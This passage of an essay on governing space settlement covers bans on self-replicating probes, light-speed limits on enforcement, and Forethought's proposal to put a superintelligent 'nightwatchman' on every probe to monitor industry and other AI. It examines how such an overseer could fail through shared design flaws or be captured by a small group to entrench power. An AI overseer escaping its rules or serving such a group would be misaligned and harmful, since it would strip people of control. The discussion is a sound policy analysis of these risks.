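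A restriction could also take effect only after a specified event, such as the space economy reaching 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. That trigger needs a careful definition, because broad estimates that count satellite television and navigation devices already put the space economy at about half of 1 per cent. The trigger could also come too late. If industry in space doubled every month while Earth's economy stood still, it would grow from 1 per cent of Earth's economy to the same size in under seven months. Diplomats would need to agree on the rules before then.

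MacAskill wants new global arrangements to be explicitly temporary, as Intelsat's first agreements were, because nobody yet knows how best to use space. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who argued that every law expires after 19 years because the earth belongs to the living generation. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 500,000-fold in 19 years, so space agreements might need much shorter terms.

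### Catching a cheat

A ban on large-scale mining would be the easiest to police, because factories and power plants take time to build and give off heat that telescopes can detect. If a company secretly built a one-gigawatt plant on an asteroid and doubled its capacity every year, inspectors would have about 14 years to find it before it matched all the power people use today. If the capacity doubled every month, they would have only about 14 months.

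MacAskill thinks the United States and China could limit industrial growth by watching each other. Each would promise to build only a certain number of power stations a year, and if one cheated, the other could retaliate the following year. This would work as long as a year of cheating did not give the cheater a decisive lead.

A ban on self-replicating machines would be harder to write. A mining base that makes everything except its own computer chips does not fully copy itself, but it could begin to as soon as its owner sent it a chip factory. Inspectors would have to judge whether a base could become self-replicating, as well as whether it already was.

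Banning departures from the solar system would be harder still, because a single launch could permanently defeat the ban. *Exploration of M31 via Black-Hole Slingshots and the "Intergalactic Imperative"* (2022) notes that it takes only one technological civilisation to colonise a galaxy, and a single self-replicating probe could start the process. Accelerating a one-kilogram probe to 99 per cent of the speed of light takes at least as much energy as humanity uses in seven or eight hours, which would be difficult to hide. But the minimum energy needed to reach 10 per cent of light speed is only about five days' output from a large power station.

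Other countries could still respond to a slow probe. It would take about 42 years to reach the nearest star, so a probe travelling at 99 per cent of light speed could leave up to 38 years later and arrive first. They probably couldn't stop a fast probe. If one left at 99 per cent of light speed and pursuers followed a month later at 99.9 per cent, the pursuers would need about nine years to catch it, but it would reach the nearest star in just over four.

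A ban on launching probes is less likely to last if more people can launch them. If 100 governments and companies each had a one in 1,000 chance of breaking the ban in any year, the chance that at least one would do so within 50 years would be over 99 per cent. If monitors stopped 99 out of every 100 attempts, the chance of a successful launch in that period would fall to about 5 per cent. Monitoring that good requires a powerful authority. In the discussion titled *We shouldn't colonize mars until we have a world government*, one participant objects that enforcing that rule would itself require a world government.

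### What waiting would cost

Delaying settlement by a million years would put only about 0.02 per cent of the reachable volume of space out of range, and in that time the Sun would use about 0.01 per cent of its lifetime energy.

People alive now would lose more from a delay. If all industry had to stay on Earth, it could use only about a hundred times as much energy as today before its waste heat warmed the planet as much as a doubling of carbon dioxide would. The world could still be very rich, but anyone hoping to use the resources of space to live longer would have to wait. A delay also wouldn't weaken a small group that already controlled Earth.

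Some philosophers want humanity to spend a long time working out what is valuable before it settles space, an idea known as the long reflection. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years. He argues that preventing irreversible change for so long would require much stronger global coordination than preventing nuclear war. In excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he also warns that people would get used to a static world. If ending the pause required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

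One commenter replied that society could keep changing in most ways and forbid only what is irreversible even in principle. Hanson answered that it is not clear that anything except extinction is irreversible if people are willing to devote enough resources to reversing it. But launching a fast probe is close to irreversible, because nobody can call it back or easily catch it. Hanson also accepts that it might be possible to slow change in a few areas for a limited time, so his criticism is much stronger against a million-year pause than against a ban of a few decades on leaving the solar system.

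Even a short ban needs a rule for how it ends. If it lapses unless countries renew it, each will prepare to launch the day it expires, which only postpones the race. If it continues until everyone agrees to end it, any country that benefits from it can keep it in place. A commenter on the night-watchman post raises a related problem. If war is banned, negotiations depend on what each side gets when talks fail. On Earth, everyone could keep the property they already have, but nobody owns the unclaimed parts of space, so there is no similar default there.

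A reader of Forethought's article on overseers suggests first expanding gradually within the solar system. Each step would increase everyone's resources tenfold, and people would see what went wrong before taking the next. The reader counts about nine steps before each person has a full share of the Sun's energy, though it would take 13 starting from today's energy use. Expanding gradually would give people practice in governing space while they could still exchange messages within hours. Somebody would still have to stop the most impatient owners from skipping steps.

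### Law at the speed of light

Past empires could hold together when messages took up to about three months, roughly as long as a nineteenth-century voyage from England to Australia. Forethought credits this observation to Kevin Kohler. By this standard, one government could rule the whole solar system, since a signal from Neptune reaches Earth in about four hours. It could not rule a colony at the nearest star, because a radio signal travels only a quarter of a light year in three months.

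If a colony 100 light years away broke an agreement, police travelling at 99 per cent of light speed could not get there until about 201 years after the offence. It would also be hard to establish what had happened. *MAD with Aliens?* (2013), a paper on deterrence between civilisations, points out that little short of a physical visit can verify a claim made over interstellar distances.

According to *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026), settlers would have no obligation to stay in contact with their original home, and differences in beliefs and technology could eventually lead to conflict with it. The risk would grow with each new colony, so a civilisation would have a reason to move all at once. *Avoiding Intellectual Stagnation* (2015) asks whether colonies founded as liberal democracies might become dictatorships, and whether anyone should try to prevent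 this or respect their independence. The owner of such a colony could rule it as he liked, because no outside court could intervene in time.

Competition might also limit how owners can use their resources. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, identifies three things that could prevent competition from deciding the future: a world government, strong coordination between independent powers, or defences so good that nobody has to compete. Without any of these, people who use resources for anything except further expansion may gradually lose out to those who only expand. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the cosmic commons*, modelled how this selection could shape settlers' behaviour at the frontier. Strong defences would let owners with other interests keep their stars, but more aggressive owners could still take the unclaimed ones.

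In *Brightening the Skies*, Crawford discusses Daniel Deudney's warning that expansion into space could lead to devastating wars between planets and to totalitarian rule. Crawford proposes a stronger United Nations or a World Space Agency, and eventually a federal government for several planets. Such a federation might work within the solar system, but Kohler's three-month limit suggests that it would struggle beyond it.

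### Galactic anarchy

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* uses the term "galactic anarchy" for a future in which settlers govern themselves with no authority above them. Good defences might protect each colony from conquest, but the paper warns that a colony could still start a wasteful race for resources, create suffering on an enormous scale, or destroy everything around it, possibly by triggering vacuum decay. This hypothetical change in empty space would spread at the speed of light and destroy all matter in its path, but nobody knows whether anyone could trigger it.

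Even rare failures become likely when there are enough colonies. If each of ten billion galaxies had a one in a million chance of containing a colony that created vast suffering, about 10,000 galaxies would have one.

Anarchy could also prevent people from making useful trades. In the paper's example, Earl lives on Earth and Andy lives in the Andromeda galaxy. Andy wants more hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and Earl wants more copies of himself. Each agrees to produce what the other wants. But from a distance, computers running copies of Earl look much like computers running hedonium, so Andy can cheat. News of the cheating would take more than two million years to reach Earl, if it ever did, and he would keep making hedonium for Andy in the meantime. Warning Andy's other trading partners could take even longer.

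The delay alone might not ruin the trade. Suppose Andy receives something worth 2 units a year to him and gives up 1 unit in return. If he cheats and Earl stops after 2.5 million years, Andy gains 5 million units. If he stays honest for ten billion years, he gains 10 billion. A patient partner therefore has a good reason to keep his word, as long as cheating is eventually discovered. The more serious problem is that Earl may never be able to check whether Andy is cheating. A partner could also cheat without consequences if his galaxy was about to drift out of contact forever.

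Funding public goods, such as scientific research or a defence against aliens, would be difficult too, because a distant government could not effectively force colonies to pay taxes.

### An overseer on every probe

Forethought proposes sending part of the government with the settlers, an idea that *AI 2040*'s space supplement mentions in passing. Each probe would carry a superintelligent "nightwatchman", named after the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal state, which only protects people and their property. People would agree on the rules before the first dangerous probe left. The nightwatchman would then monitor industry and other AI in the new colony closely enough to remain stronger than anyone there.

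The nightwatchman would prevent serious violations instead of punishing them afterwards, and it would stop any probe from leaving without a copy of itself on board. Earl and Andy could also ask it to enforce their contract. Andy's nightwatchman would check whether his computers were running copies of Earl, so Earl would not have to wait millions of years to find out. The nightwatchman might also collect taxes, and it would accept new rules from a legitimate authority.

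The timing matters because colonies that started without a nightwatchman might outrun or overpower one sent later. Probes that were very slow or could not copy themselves might not need a nightwatchman. But an exemption based on speed alone would be risky, because a slow probe that could copy itself might build a faster one at its destination.

Forethought wants the expected number of failures across all colonies, for all time, to be well below one. If there were one nightwatchman per star in ten billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, the chance that any given nightwatchman ever failed would have to be less than one in 10^21. Backups and error correction could help prevent random faults, but they wouldn't fix a design flaw, which every copy would share.

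Using several designs would limit the damage from any one flaw but make it more likely that at least one design was flawed. With ten independent designs, each with a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw, the chance of at least one such flaw would be nearly 10 per cent. That might be acceptable if a flaw affected only a tenth of the colonies, but not if one colony could destroy all the others.

### Who would control the overseers?

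The nightwatchman could make the technofeudal scenario permanent instead of preventing it. If a few people owned most galaxies when the probes left, the nightwatchman would protect their property from everyone else. Lermen argued that owning galaxies means little unless someone enforces the ownership, which the nightwatchman would do.

In a colony where one man owns the star and 10,000 settlers own nothing, minimal rules against attack, slavery and theft would stop him from enslaving the settlers and them from seizing his solar collectors. He could still raise the price of electricity whenever they criticised him. If the rules also included taxes, the nightwatchman could take part of the star's energy each year and share it among the settlers. This could happen quickly because the energy would stay in the colony, but redistributing resources between galaxies would be much harder.

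Rules that allow redistribution also give more power to whoever can change them. An official who could set the tax rate for every colony could make any owner poor. People who wrote minimal rules would have less continuing influence, but they would still decide what counted as property and theft. They could have more power than any owner, particularly if they could amend the rules later.

Forethought suggests that everyone might vote on new prohibitions, but does not specify who could vote or how the vote would work. Collecting votes from across the Milky Way could take about 100,000 years, and some distant colonies would eventually be unable to receive the results. If the results were sent from the solar system, a group that seized power there might send false ones and gain control of colonies it could never have conquered.

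One safeguard would be to let updates ban newly discovered weapons but never change ownership or voting rights. This would limit what a group that had seized power on Earth could do, but it would also prevent anyone from correcting an unfair distribution of property.

The night-watchman post proposes a different kind of overseer, which would keep the peace on Earth and block premature claims to space. It would do more to prevent a technofeudal future because it could act before anyone had claimed the solar system. Changing its rules or retiring it would require a consensus of the major powers, which would give each of them a veto, including any ruled by a few owners. The post advises against naming the United States and China in the rules, since they might no longer be important in 100 years. A commenter points out that people could still gradually lose influence while the overseer kept the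 peace.

Both proposals need a strong authority to get started. Putting a nightwatchman on every probe requires controlling every launch from the solar system. A broad coalition might use that control to protect everyone, but a small group that already had it could write the rules in its own favor.

### Freedom, slavery and torture

Some people would object to any permanent overseer, however fair its rules. Pope's *Ends of History and Future Histories in the Longue Duree* considers a future with many different societies and a few firm rules, including bans on interstellar war and runaway colonisation. Some libertarians might call these rules tyranny, but Pope replies that without them, a few selfish people could permanently prevent astronomically many others from having good lives. This is a good argument for limiting what owners may take, but it leaves open how much surveillance people should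 accept.

Forethought thinks nightwatchmen might have to monitor every large industrial site, but wants them to leave people alone otherwise. The nightwatchmen could also switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted too far apart to affect one another. On some cosmological theories, most people would live after that point, so they would escape surveillance but lose protection against cruelty within their own galaxy. Forethought would not trust any current government with such a system, and says it would probably oppose the plan without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

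Even a narrow set of rules could be difficult to write. A forum commenter, UmamiCuboid, objects that laws against slavery and torture are neither sufficient nor particularly well defined. A law against slavery would have to specify whether it covers a settler who signs a lifetime labour contract to pay for her journey, people created to enjoy obeying their owner, or AI workers that cannot refuse an order. Whether hurting a simulated person counts as torture would depend on whether simulated people can suffer.

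A few words in an agreement can matter a great deal. The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in the United States in 1865 except as punishment for crime, and southern states then leased convicts to plantations and mines. If an authority had enforced that wording forever, nobody could have removed the exception.

Broader wording would make new cases easier to handle but give the nightwatchman more power to interpret the rules. The night-watchman post suggests that an overseer could resolve unclear cases by simulating a panel of people and following whatever they agreed on. Somebody would still have to choose the panel, and a ruler who filled it with friends could change what the rules meant without amending the text.
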